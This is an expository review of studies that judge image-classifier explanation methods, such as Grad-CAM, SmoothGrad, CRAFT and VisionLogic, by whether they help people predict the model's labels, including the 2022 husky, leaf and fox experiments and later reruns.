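# Judging interpretability methods by whether they help people predict a model

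## Why prediction is used as a test of understanding

Interpretability researchers try to explain how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. They have many explanation methods but no agreed way to tell which are good. Colin, Fel and colleagues proposed a behavioural test in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021; final version 2022). People study a model's decisions together with explanations of them, then predict its decisions on new inputs without seeing any explanations. If the explanations taught them something about the model, they should predict better than people who studied the same decisions without explanations. Both the idea behind this test and the doubts about it are older than the paper.

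### Classifiers and attribution maps

The model in their test was an image classifier, a program that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "wolf". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure sets the parameters using labelled examples. The network computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score, without indicating which part of the photograph mattered.

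An attribution map, or heatmap, is the most common attempt to supply this. This overlay marks the pixels or regions that a method scores as important to the decision. Colin and colleagues tested six methods, most of which rely on the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when a pixel's value changes slightly.

- Saliency takes the size of the gradient at each pixel as that pixel's importance.
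- Gradient times Input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value, a step meant to sharpen the map.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the sum by the distance each pixel has moved.
- SmoothGrad makes many noisy copies of the image (80 in this case) and averages their gradients.
- Grad-CAM works on the network's last convolutional layer, a coarse grid of detected patterns, where it weights each pattern by its average gradient, adds them up, keeps the positive part and stretches the result to the size of the image.
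- Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls.

The six can give quite different maps for the same photograph and the same network, so a user needs some reason to prefer one.

### Faithfulness and the Deletion metric

Prediction has usually been used as a test in order to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) argued for keeping people out of this measurement altogether. For example, a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it. A map that highlights the road is then correct, but it would score lower if it were compared with a box that a person had drawn around the car.

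Their alternative is the Deletion metric. For a photograph that the network labels "goldfish", they rank the pixels by score in the map, blank out the highest-scored ones, run the network again, and record the probability it now gives to "goldfish". They continue down the ranking until the whole image is gone, then plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If the highest-scored pixels are the ones the network depends on, the curve drops early and the area under it is small, so a small area is a good score.

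The weakness of blanking out pixels is that some value has to replace them. Petsiuk and colleagues already saw this problem when they reversed the procedure and added important pixels to an empty canvas. An oval region on plain grey, for example, might lead the network to report a balloon. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) makes the same point about masks that follow the content of the image, since they can introduce a new shape.

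*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with *What I Cannot Predict*, ran Deletion on more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 photographs, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement value. It also proves that this happens even in a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. Setting pixel i to zero lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ, so the best map ranks pixels by weight times value, as Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion do. Adding random noise ξ to the pixel instead changes the score by wᵢξ, which doesn't depend on the pixel's value, so Saliency and SmoothGrad become the best methods. In the same model, a dark pixel with a large weight is therefore almost irrelevant when pixels are set to zero and highly important when noise is added.

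More natural replacements also cause problems. Suppose a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and an image generator fills each removed region with something plausible. The generator will replace snow with snow, so the class score will stay high and Deletion will give a poor score to the map that correctly highlighted the snow. Picard and colleagues propose a replacement computed from the network itself, which works better. But even a perfect faithfulness score would only describe how a map relates to a network, not whether people learn anything from looking at the map. Colin and colleagues found that faithfulness scores were a poor guide to whether people do.

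### The argument from prediction

Colin and colleagues start their case for a prediction test with the linear classifier, which people often call interpretable. They argue that it deserves the name because a person can form a mental picture of it and work out its output for an input they have never seen. For example, if a model of apartment prices adds $350,000 for every bathroom, anyone who knows this can predict how much a second bathroom will raise the estimate. On this view, understanding a model's rules means being able to use them to predict its output. They call a person who tries to do this a meta-predictor.

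Simulatability, the older word for this property, has a strict and a loose sense. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gave the strict sense, in which a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses a definition of this kind. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, require only that a person can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, by any method. Large networks fail the strict test with or without an explanation, so only the loose sense can separate helpful explanations of them from useless ones.

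A prediction test also measures whether people can understand an explanation, which faithfulness leaves out. The most complete explanation of a network is the full list of its parameters, which determines every output. For a standard classifier, that list contains tens of millions of numbers, far too many for anyone to use. A short rule may be easy to grasp but wrong about the network. Colin and colleagues call this a trade-off between completeness and understandability. A prediction test penalises both failures, because people guess badly when an explanation is unreadable or misleading.

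### Where prediction and understanding come apart

Anyone who can add can predict the sums a pocket calculator will give without knowing how its circuits work. An image classifier can be even easier to predict. If it is right nine times in ten, a person who correctly names the animal in each photograph will predict its answer nine times in ten.

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that gave 1,000 people worksheets breaking a tiny neural network into multiplications and additions. Of the 930 people whose answers were kept, 556 reached the correct yes-or-no output. The experimenters then altered one input slightly and asked for the new output, without providing blanks for redoing the arithmetic. This time 499 were right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. For decision trees, which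 are flow charts of simple questions, the corresponding figures were 717 and 719. The comparison favors the trees, because a person can rerun a flow chart by eye. Still, many people had carried out the network's entire computation without learning enough about how it responds to its input to predict the effect of a small change.

People can also know a model's mechanism and still predict its output poorly, even when the model is linear. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 1,250 people for an experiment on New York apartment prices, and most of them had to guess what a linear model would estimate. The model used either two features or eight, and only some people saw its coefficients. Those who saw two coefficients guessed best. Those who saw all eight guessed worst, behind even the people who saw no coefficients,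 although they had the complete mechanism. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the fact, but it appeared again in a second experiment with 750 new people. So the linear classifier supports the argument from prediction only when it has few features. Lipton had warned that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

The same experiment suggests that being able to predict a model does not ensure that people will correct its errors. The model's estimate for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high, and people who saw the model's coefficients corrected it less than people who did not. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish a person's understanding of the model's decisions, which is all a prediction test measures, from their understanding of the task and of the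 model's errors.

Comparing groups answers the calculator objection. Someone who predicts the model's label by identifying the animal themselves can do so with or without an attribution map, so that skill helps both groups equally. Colin and colleagues measure what explanations add by scoring the accuracy of people who trained with them relative to that of people who trained without them.

This answers part of the objection. A gain in prediction accuracy shows that people learned something that works on images like those in the test. They may have learned a rule of thumb such as "snow means wolf", which correctly describes the network's behaviour but doesn't explain how the network detects snow or predict how it would respond to an unfamiliar kind of photograph. Chen and colleagues would not see much missing here, because they count knowledge of the mechanism, such as which features matter,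 as part of knowing the model's decisions. But two networks can give the same answers through different computations, and no test on those answers can show which computation a person has understood.

A result is harder to interpret when the explanation doesn't improve people's predictions. The full parameter list would fail a prediction test, and the eight coefficients did fail one, though both are accurate. Failure shows that these people got nothing they could use in the time they had. That is a serious result for a method meant to help people, but it doesn't show whether the explanation is accurate.

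### Human studies before 2022

Early studies of how people use explanations measured trust. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, a method that fits a small linear model to a classifier's behaviour around a single input and reports which parts of the input have the most weight. They tested it on a deliberately bad classifier. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, so the classifier answered "wolf" when there was snow and "husky" otherwise. They showed ten of its decisions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or background as a feature it might be using. After the students saw the same images with LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. No comparison group saw the images twice without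 explanations, so some of the increase in mentions of snow may come from the second viewing. The students also never had to predict anything. Colin and colleagues say their own test differs in this respect, because it measures understanding directly instead of asking about trust.

Hase and Bansal tested whether five explanation methods helped people predict two classifiers, one that judged film reviews positive or negative and one that guessed from census-style records whether a person earned over $50,000. The 32 undergraduates in the study gave 2,166 responses. In one task, they studied 16 examples, predicted the model's outputs on new inputs, studied the same 16 examples with explanations, and then repeated their predictions. In the other, they predicted how the model would respond to an edited version of an input. The researchers balanced the items so that guessing the true answer would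 be right only half the time. Across both tasks, LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, and no other pairing of method and data gave a clear gain. When the results were grouped by task instead, a method that showed similar known cases raised accuracy on edited inputs by about 10 points. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they would answer correctly.

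Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested whether attribution maps help people predict an image classifier's mistakes. They used photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, that a classifier had got wrong. The 150 online workers saw each photograph with its true label and picked the classifier's wrong answer from five options. In one condition, they also saw a set of maps, including Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. The maps lowered accuracy from 81% to 73%. Most workers had served in both conditions, so Shen and Huang ran another experiment with separate groups, in which accuracy was 63% with the maps and 73% without. The losses were largest where the classifier had confused things that look alike or had relied on an object's surroundings.

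Colin and colleagues found faults in the design of both prediction studies. Shen and Huang left the maps on the screen while people guessed, which risks label leakage. This happens when an explanation gives away the model's answer without showing how the model reaches it. For example, if the map lit up the left half of the picture for every "wolf", people could score perfectly. But leakage can hardly explain Shen and Huang's result, because it would have raised the scores of people with maps, and those scores fell.

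In their first task, Hase and Bansal hid explanations during the prediction rounds but showed the true labels during the study phase. Those labels don't help people learn to predict a model, and they may lead people to predict the truth instead. The same students also always worked without explanations first and then with them. Accuracy rose in nine of that study's ten pairings of method and data, mostly by a few points, but practice alone could produce such a pattern. In their own experiment, Colin and colleagues hid the explanations at test time, dropped the true labels, and assigned each participant to a single condition.

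## The 2022 experiment: procedure, score and results

Colin and colleagues ran their test on three pairs of classes: huskies and wolves, two families of leaves, and kit foxes and red foxes. For each pair they formed eight groups of participants. Six groups trained with attribution maps, one method per group. A baseline group saw images and the classifier's predictions without any explanation. A control group saw a map of what tends to catch the eye in the image, which a program had computed from the image alone, without using the classifier. Researchers also call this a saliency map, but it is unrelated to the attribution method named Saliency.

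### One participant's route through the test

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, took part in the husky and wolf experiment. The job paid $1.40 and was expected to take five to eight minutes. Workers first did a practice round about cats, a simplified version of the task that taught them to read attribution maps and infer a classifier's rule from them. The round ended with five test images, and the researchers discarded the data of anyone who got any of them wrong on the first try.

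The worker then reads the instructions, which explain that the classifier makes mistakes and that the job is to predict its answers. Next comes a short quiz, which includes questions on whether the AI is always correct and whether the training examples will stay available during the test. The researchers also exclude anyone who misses a question on the first try.

The worker then joins one of the eight groups, in this case the one with Grad-CAM maps. The main part has three sessions. In each session, the worker first studies five photographs, each shown with the classifier's label and a Grad-CAM map. One might show a husky in the snow, with the label "wolf" and a map that is brightest over the snow. The worker then sees seven new photographs without labels or maps and picks the label they think the classifier gave each one. The session's five training examples stay on the same page for reference.

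Each test also contains a catch trial, which repeats one of the training images while its answer is still on the page. Someone who gets this wrong is probably not paying attention, so the researchers drop anyone who fails any of the three catch trials. By the end, the worker has studied 15 images and predicted the classifier's label for 21 new ones.

### What the safeguards prevent

Hiding the maps during the test prevents label leakage. The training examples stay on the page because people may understand a rule and then forget the examples that taught it to them, a problem Hase and Bansal's participants had.

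Each worker is given only one condition, which keeps practice from inflating the scores. This also lets a researcher test a new method by recruiting one more group, for about $50 per scenario, and comparing it with the existing groups.

The control group accounts for the possibility that any colourful overlay makes people look harder at the training images. If that alone improved their predictions, the control group would improve too.

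The last safeguard is the choice of images. In the husky and fox experiments, the classifier was wrong about half of the images people saw, so someone who only names the animal will score 50%, the same as guessing at random. To do better, they have to learn something about the classifier.

Colin and colleagues did not control for prior knowledge this way for the leaves, because they did not expect Mechanical Turk workers to know any botany. But people could still learn to tell the two leaf families apart during training. If the classifier usually named the family correctly, they would then predict its answers well without knowing which features it used.

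The researchers collected data from 1,150 people and analysed 723 of them, with 242 for the huskies, 240 for the leaves and 241 for the foxes, or about 30 per group. More than a third were left out of the analysis, so the results describe careful workers who had already shown they could read a heatmap. The practice round and the quiz came before people were split into groups, so these two filters could not favour any method. The catch trials came afterwards and could in principle have removed more people from one group than another.

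### The Utility score

The score compares two groups that have studied the same number of examples, K. Write f(x) for the classifier's label on a new image x, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) for the prediction of a person who trained on K examples with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) for the prediction of a person who trained without them. Then:

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

The zero is slightly misleading, since people in the baseline group also studied K examples, just without the explanations. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference, and a score of 1.10 means people with explanations were right 10% more often. The formula doesn't use the true label, so people get credit for predicting the classifier's mistakes.

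For Grad-CAM on the huskies and wolves, the calculation goes as follows:

- After 5 training images, accuracy was 77.6% with maps and 55.7% without, a ratio of 1.39.
- After 10 images, it was 85.7% and 66.2%, a ratio of 1.29.
- After 15 images, it was 84.1% and 62.9%, a ratio of 1.34.

The average of the three ratios is 1.34, which matches the published Utility score. Colin and colleagues, however, define the score as the area under the curve that joins the three ratios. The usual way of computing that area, rescaled so that the baseline stays at 1, gives the middle session twice the weight of each of the others and comes to 1.33. Across the whole table, the plain average matches the published figures to within about 0.01. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reprints the experiment with the same definition and figures. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion,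 but the average is the better choice for reproducing the scores.

In plainer terms, people who trained with Grad-CAM predicted about 17 of the 21 test images correctly, and people without maps about 13.

The score is a ratio, so its maximum depends on how well the baseline group did. People without explanations averaged 61.6% on the huskies, so a perfect method would score about 1.62 there. They averaged 75.2% on the leaves, which lowers the maximum to about 1.33. No method could have equalled Grad-CAM's husky score on the leaves. The scores can rank methods within a scenario, but a lower score on the leaves doesn't by itself mean that people learned less from the maps.

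### Results in the three scenarios

The table gives the Utility scores. An asterisk marks a method whose group did significantly better than the baseline group.

| Condition | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
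| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Average accuracy without explanations | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |

The husky and wolf case represents bias detection, where a user wants to find out whether a classifier relies on something it shouldn't. Colin and colleagues used InceptionV1, the network that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had used, and similar photographs that led it to classify images by their background. They chose this case partly to check their own method, since the earlier study had already found that explanations help people notice the snow.

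Colin and colleagues compared the eight groups using an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the differences among people within each group. The groups differed by far more than would be expected by chance (F(7, 234) = 9.19, p < .001), and a person's group accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores. They then compared pairs of groups with Tukey's test, which adjusts for the number of comparisons. Grad-CAM (p < .001), Occlusion (p = .01) and SmoothGrad (p = .034) scored significantly higher than the baseline. Colin and colleagues conclude that all six methods were useful because all six scored above 1, but the tests support that conclusion for only these three.

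The leaves represent a case where a classifier has found a strategy that people don't know. The researchers picked two plant families, Betulaceae (the birch family) and Celastraceae (the bittersweet family), that people can't tell apart by leaf outline, so they have to look at details such as the veins or the leaf's edge. Experts on fossil plants face the same problem. The groups again differed (F(7, 232) = 4.29, p < .001), but the condition explained only about 4% of the variation. Saliency (p = .004), SmoothGrad (p = .007) and Integrated Gradients (p = .03) beat the baseline.

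Integrated Gradients passed with an average accuracy of 83.4%, while Grad-CAM and Occlusion failed with 82.6%. The difference is less than a fifth of an image per person, so the leaf results provide little evidence about which of these methods is better. They better support the conclusion that attribution maps in general help a little on this task.

The fox task represents the use of explanations to understand a model's failures. The classifier was a ResNet50, a widely used network, trained on ImageNet. Colin and colleagues chose kit foxes and red foxes because the network confuses them often enough to supply equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions. No method helped. The scores ran from 0.90 for Grad-CAM, the best method on the huskies, to 1.00 for Saliency. The eight groups did not differ significantly (F(7, 233) = 1.26, p > .05), so the low scores are not evidence that the maps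 did harm.

The researchers also checked whether more useful maps let people finish faster, and found no such pattern. Among people who trained with attribution maps, those with Grad-CAM were the fastest on both the huskies (169 seconds on average) and the leaves (155 seconds), though other methods scored higher on the leaves.

### Why Saliency did poorly on huskies and well on leaves

Saliency tied with Gradient times Input for the lowest score of the six methods on the huskies, and with SmoothGrad for the highest on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that this depends on the size of the features the classifier uses. The husky classifier relies on the background, which is large and coarse. Saliency plots the gradient, which can change abruptly from one pixel to the next, so a large important area appears as small scattered spots. A viewer can't easily tell whether the classifier is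 using the whole area or a complicated combination of details.

SmoothGrad averages out this noise, and it scored 1.20 on the huskies, compared with 1.06 for Saliency. The two methods scored the same on the leaves. There the classifier seems to rely on veins and edges, and because these features are already fine-grained, the noise obscures them less and smoothing helps little.

The same reasoning would explain why Grad-CAM and Occlusion did best on the huskies but lost their lead on the leaves. Grad-CAM's grid and Occlusion's patches (a tenth of the image's size) are too coarse to isolate a vein. Colin and colleagues add that people seem to need more time to learn from these coarse maps. Occlusion's scores fit this, rising from 78.8% to 86.1% between the first and second sessions, but Grad-CAM's started at 81.9% and stayed within two points of that.

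This explanation came after the results, and the experiment did not vary feature size alone. It fits the husky scores well, where the gaps are large, but on the leaves Saliency led Grad-CAM and Occlusion by only two percentage points. Gradient times Input also produces fine-grained maps, yet it scored lowest of the six methods on the leaves, so fine detail alone can't explain why a map was useful there.

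### The claims about SmoothGrad and the control map

Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful of the methods they tested. That is fair if "most useful" means most consistent, because only SmoothGrad beat the baseline on both the huskies and the leaves. On the huskies, however, Grad-CAM raised average accuracy by 21 percentage points and SmoothGrad by 12. These results favor Grad-CAM for someone who suspects that a classifier is relying on the background, and SmoothGrad as a starting point for someone who doesn't know what kind of feature to expect.

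Their claim about the control map is harder to defend. They report that maps with no information about the classifier reduced people's accuracy, and suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The control group scored below the baseline on the huskies (0.95) and the foxes (0.94). But on the leaves it scored 1.02 and was slightly ahead of the baseline in all three sessions.

The two lower scores are also weak evidence. The husky gap is three percentage points, and a gap of more than nine points in favour of Integrated Gradients was not significant in the same experiment. On the foxes, the analysis found no reliable differences among any of the groups. It is safer to conclude that an uninformative map made no detectable difference. That is enough for the control to show that the gains on the huskies and leaves did not come simply from having a map to look at.

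### Limits of the design

The participants were lay people, and Colin and colleagues note that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert. An engineer who knows that gradients are noisy might read a Saliency map of a husky differently from a Mechanical Turk worker.

The researchers used only two classes in every task so that participants would not have to keep track of more. They point out that any larger problem can be recast as one class against all the others. This is mathematically correct, but the recast task may be much harder to learn. A person can learn the rule "snow means wolf" from a handful of photographs, but a rule that separates wolves from the other 999 classes in ImageNet would have to cover far more varied images.

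Fifteen training images is also very few, and averaging over sessions favors methods that people learn from quickly. On the huskies, the Saliency group began below the baseline, at 53.9%, but reached 73.3% by the last session, the same as the Integrated Gradients group. Saliency's overall score of 1.06 mostly reflects this slow start. The methods might rank differently for people who work with a classifier for weeks.

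The groups were also small. Thirty people answering seven questions give 210 answers per session, so chance alone will often move a group's accuracy by about three points in either direction. Errors in the baseline group's accuracy matter most, because that accuracy is the denominator of every score in the scenario. If the husky baseline had been three points higher, Grad-CAM's score would have been 1.28 instead of 1.34.

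Finally, each scenario uses only one classifier and one pair of classes. The fox experiment tests how people learn about one network's confusion of two similar species, and other kinds of failure might be easier to explain. The choice of photographs may also matter a good deal. When Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reran the fox task in *VisionLogic*, people without explanations scored 84% to 89%, compared with 59% to 62% in the original.

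## Why heatmaps failed on the fox images, and what later studies found

None of the six heatmap methods helped people predict how the network would label kit foxes and red foxes. Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons: the maps might misrepresent the network, be too complicated to read, or leave out something people need. For each reason, they chose an automatic measure, computed it for all six methods in all three scenarios, and compared the 18 results with the Utility scores.

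### Faithfulness

Colin and colleagues checked whether the heatmaps failed on the foxes because they were unusually unfaithful, since a map that highlights the wrong pixels can't teach anyone the network's rule. They used the Deletion metric, which blanks out the highest-scored pixels first, and found no pattern in the scores that could explain the failure. On the huskies and leaves, where maps did help, some of the least useful methods had some of the best Deletion scores.

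Two other faithfulness metrics, Insertion and μFidelity, predicted Utility no better. Insertion reverses Deletion by restoring the highest-scored pixels first and measuring how quickly the network's confidence rises. μFidelity blanks out random sets of pixels and measures whether the class score falls most for the sets the map rates most important.

Colin and colleagues even suggest that too much attention to faithfulness may make explanations less useful. They describe the relationship as weak, so it is limited evidence for that claim, and it may come from a flaw in the faithfulness metric. In the linear model that Picard and colleagues analysed, setting removed pixels to zero favors some methods, including Gradient times Input. That method had the lowest Utility on the leaves and tied for the lowest on the huskies, so a metric biased towards it could show a negative relationship with Utility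 even if faithful maps do help people.

Deletion scores are also hard to compare between scenarios, because the area under the curve depends partly on the network's confidence on the intact photograph, and the scenarios did not all use the same network. The results are a good reason not to choose a heatmap by its Deletion score, but they don't show whether faithfulness itself matters.

### Complexity

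A faithful map may still be too intricate for people to use. The ideal measure of intricacy would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an image. No general procedure can compute it, so Colin and colleagues used the size of each map after JPEG compression, which needs more space for fine detail than for smooth areas. Earlier research had found that such estimates agree well with people's ratings of how complex natural images look.

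The correlation was strong on the huskies, where the simplest maps were the most useful, but the result on the leaves was inconclusive. The fox maps did not differ enough in complexity to explain why they failed. Colin and colleagues add that compressed size may not fully capture how complex a map looks to a person.

Something other than simplicity may explain the husky correlation. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, so its maps should compress well, while Saliency's scattered dots should not. But Grad-CAM may have done well because its coarse maps suited the large background area that the husky classifier relies on. Simple maps had no clear advantage on the leaves, where the important features are small, although they should have if simple maps were better in general.

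### "Where" without "what"

Colin and colleagues favor the explanation that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influence the network, but not which features in those parts it responds to. A map may highlight an animal's ears, for example, without showing whether the network responds to a pointed tip or a broad base. People can work out the rule themselves when the highlighted regions of the two classes look very different, as snow and grass do, but the map is of little help when both classes have similar ears.

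To test this, the researchers took the patches each method highlighted most strongly in the two classes and measured how alike they looked. They used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares images using a neural network's internal responses and approximates human judgements of similarity well. LPIPS measures difference, so they report 1 − LPIPS, where a higher score means the patches look more alike. The table gives this score, with Utility in brackets. An asterisk marks a method that significantly beat the baseline.

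| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.304 (1.06) | 0.334 (1.13*) | 0.378 (1.00) |
| Gradient times Input | 0.309 (1.06) | 0.440 (1.05) | 0.378 (0.95) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 (1.15) | 0.411 (1.11*) | 0.388 (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.285 (1.20*) | 0.286 (1.13*) | 0.384 (0.93) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.241 (1.34*) | 0.312 (1.10) | 0.380 (0.90) |
| Occlusion | 0.282 (1.22*) | 0.277 (1.10) | 0.410 (0.92) |

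Colin and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between how similar the patches are and how useful the heatmaps are. They suggest that beyond a certain similarity, heatmaps may stop helping no matter how faithful or simple they are. Across the 18 pairs in the table, the correlation is about −0.75, but the scores don't support such a threshold. The fox similarities run from 0.378 to 0.410. Integrated Gradients on the leaves has a higher similarity, 0.411, and still helped people (Utility 1.11, p = .03). Gradient times Input on the leaves has the highest similarity of all, and its Utility was also slightly above 1, though not significantly.

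The correlation also varies a good deal between scenarios. It is about −0.97 on the huskies. On the leaves it is −0.62, but it is close to zero among the five methods other than Gradient times Input. On the foxes it is −0.31, and the Utility differences there may be due to chance.

Even the overall correlation is weaker evidence than 18 data points would suggest, because the six methods in each scenario share a network, a set of photographs and a baseline group. Only three cases bear on why the foxes were different, and one of them is a failure, so anything peculiar to the fox task would correlate with that failure.

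Besides patch similarity, another possible explanation is that the fox network confused different photographs for different reasons. It had learned to separate 1,000 classes, whereas the husky classifier followed one simple rule about backgrounds. If the fox network's mistakes had no common cause, people could not have learned a general rule from 15 examples, whatever the explanations showed.

Fel's thesis considers another possibility, that the network's way of classifying images is too unlike human reasoning. It proposes changing the network instead of the explanation method, with a training routine that rewards the network for imitating human explanations as well as for giving the right label. Networks trained with this routine used more human-like strategies and were also more accurate.

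On their project website, Colin and colleagues conclude that making heatmaps more faithful or less complex is not a promising direction, and they call for methods that add information about "what". An earlier study discussed in their paper gave some reason for caution. Sixt and colleagues (2022) asked people to identify the features that biased a classifier trained on artificial images, and concept-based explanations, which show recurring visual patterns that a network uses, did not help.

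### CRAFT: adding the "what"

A more direct test is to give people the missing information and see whether they predict better. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) introduced a concept-based method to supply that information and tested it in the same three scenarios. All four researchers who ran the original experiment also worked on *CRAFT*.

In one example from the CRAFT paper, a ResNet50 labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap highlights part of the picture but doesn't explain the mistake. CRAFT finds two influential concepts, which look like dirt and ski pants. Both are common in the network's "shovel" photographs, many of which show people clearing snow. The network apparently mistook the astronaut's suit for ski pants.

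CRAFT finds such concepts in four steps.

1. It collects images that the network assigns to a class, including the mistakes, and cuts them into smaller crops.
2. It runs each crop through part of the network and records the activations, which are the strengths of the network's internal responses. These form a table A, with one row per crop and one column per response.
3. It approximates A by the product of two smaller tables, A ≈ UWᵀ. Each column of W is a concept, meaning a pattern of responses that tends to recur. Each row of U lists how much of every concept a crop contains.
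4. It shows people the crops that contain the most of a concept, so that they can see what the concept looks like.

U and W cannot contain negative numbers, so CRAFT can only build each crop by adding concepts together. This tends to produce concepts that people can recognise. For the class "chain saw", they include the engine, the blade, a human head and a tree trunk.

Some of these concepts may hardly affect the network's decision. To find out which ones matter, CRAFT weakens the concepts by random amounts, runs the altered activations through the rest of the network and measures how much of the variation in the output each concept causes. It also draws a heatmap for each important concept, so people see what the network responded to and where.

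On the huskies, CRAFT scored a Utility of 1.53, close to the maximum of about 1.62. People who trained with it predicted 94% of the labels correctly, compared with 82% for Grad-CAM, the best heatmap method. On the leaves, CRAFT scored 1.15, slightly ahead of Saliency and SmoothGrad at 1.13. On the foxes, it scored 0.87, below the baseline and all six heatmap methods.

CRAFT had its largest advantage on the huskies and none on the foxes, which is nearly the opposite of what the "what" explanation predicts. If heatmaps fail because the highlighted patches look alike, extra information about those patches should help most on the foxes and least on the huskies, where snow and grass are easy to tell apart. CRAFT may have helped on the huskies by making an already visible rule more obvious, since a set of crops that all show snow is hard to misread.

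The fox result doesn't rule out the explanation, because CRAFT may not have made clear what the model was detecting. It shows people a group of crops without a description, so they have to work out what the crops have in common. If the relevant feature is the exact shape of an ear, a group of ears may be no clearer than a heatmap. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to define and that people may read their own expectations into them. They suggest adding captions.

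However, people can usually see that a CRAFT concept is coherent. In a separate experiment, 73 people looked at sets of five crops and tried to pick the one that came from a different concept. Machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time and other people 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. The experiment did not ask them to predict what the network would do.

The comparison with the baseline also has a weakness. The baseline accuracies in *CRAFT* match those of the 2022 experiment to the decimal, and the paper lists new participants only for the concept-based methods, so it compares people recruited at different times. The abstract describes a significant improvement in two scenarios, but the paper reports no significance test for the Utility scores. The husky gain is large enough to convince without one, but the lead over the best heatmaps on the leaves is only about a quarter of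 an image per person.

### VisionLogic and the rerun of CRAFT

*ConSim* (2025) adapts the protocol so that language models can stand in for the participants. *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) repeats it with people to test VisionLogic, a method for linking a network's decisions to specific features and image regions.

A classifier's final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of features that earlier layers extracted from the photograph. In the revised version of the paper, VisionLogic ranks these features by how much they contribute to the predicted class, then adds them one at a time until they reproduce the prediction. With a ResNet50, one feature is enough for a typical photograph.

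VisionLogic next searches for the part of the photograph that activates the feature. It blurs a region and, if the feature's activation falls below a threshold set from training images, draws boxes around that region. A person can then compare the boxes from many photographs and decide what they have in common, such as a beak or a fox's ears.

Geng and colleagues regard this blurring test as stronger evidence than finding that a concept tends to appear alongside a response. But in a check on 100 photographs with a ResNet50, VisionLogic found a region for 90% of the features it tested, and the typical region covered 46% of the image. Randomly placed boxes of similar size passed the same test for 81% of the features, so passing it doesn't mean that the boxes have isolated a particular object or body part.

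For the human experiment, Geng and colleagues recruited 531 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and analysed responses from 465 of them. They assigned each person to a baseline group, a control group, or a group that trained with VisionLogic, CRAFT or the older concept-based method ACE. The table compares the results with CRAFT's original scores.

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Second task | Foxes |
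|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, original test | 1.53 | 1.15 (leaves) | 0.87 |
| CRAFT, rerun | 0.89 | 1.00 (otters and beavers) | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 (otters and beavers) | 0.98 |

VisionLogic significantly beat the baseline only on the huskies (p = .030). Its gain on the otters and beavers was not significant (p = .156), although it significantly outperformed CRAFT and ACE there. The five groups did not differ significantly on the foxes (p = .058).

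The most striking change is in CRAFT's husky score. People who trained with CRAFT predicted 94% of the labels correctly in the original test but only 61% in the rerun, slightly below the new baseline. The experiment had also changed, so the lower score alone doesn't show that the first result was wrong.

- The leaf photographs were no longer available, so Geng and colleagues used otters and beavers, which many people can already tell apart, unlike the two leaf families.
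- Every method showed its explanations as boxes. This kept the presentation equal, but boxes are VisionLogic's own format and may have hidden some of what made CRAFT useful.
- The three training sessions contained 5, 10 and 15 images. In 2022 each session had 5.
- The fox baseline was 84% to 89%, far above the 2022 figure.

The high baselines left little room for explanations to improve predictions on the last two tasks. The published scores imply that people without explanations were right about 89% of the time on the otters and beavers, so even perfect predictions would have earned a Utility of only about 1.12. VisionLogic scored 1.10, close to that maximum. On the foxes, the maximum was about 1.17. The fox task was easier than in 2022, whatever the reason, so the two sets of scores don't measure performance on the same problem.

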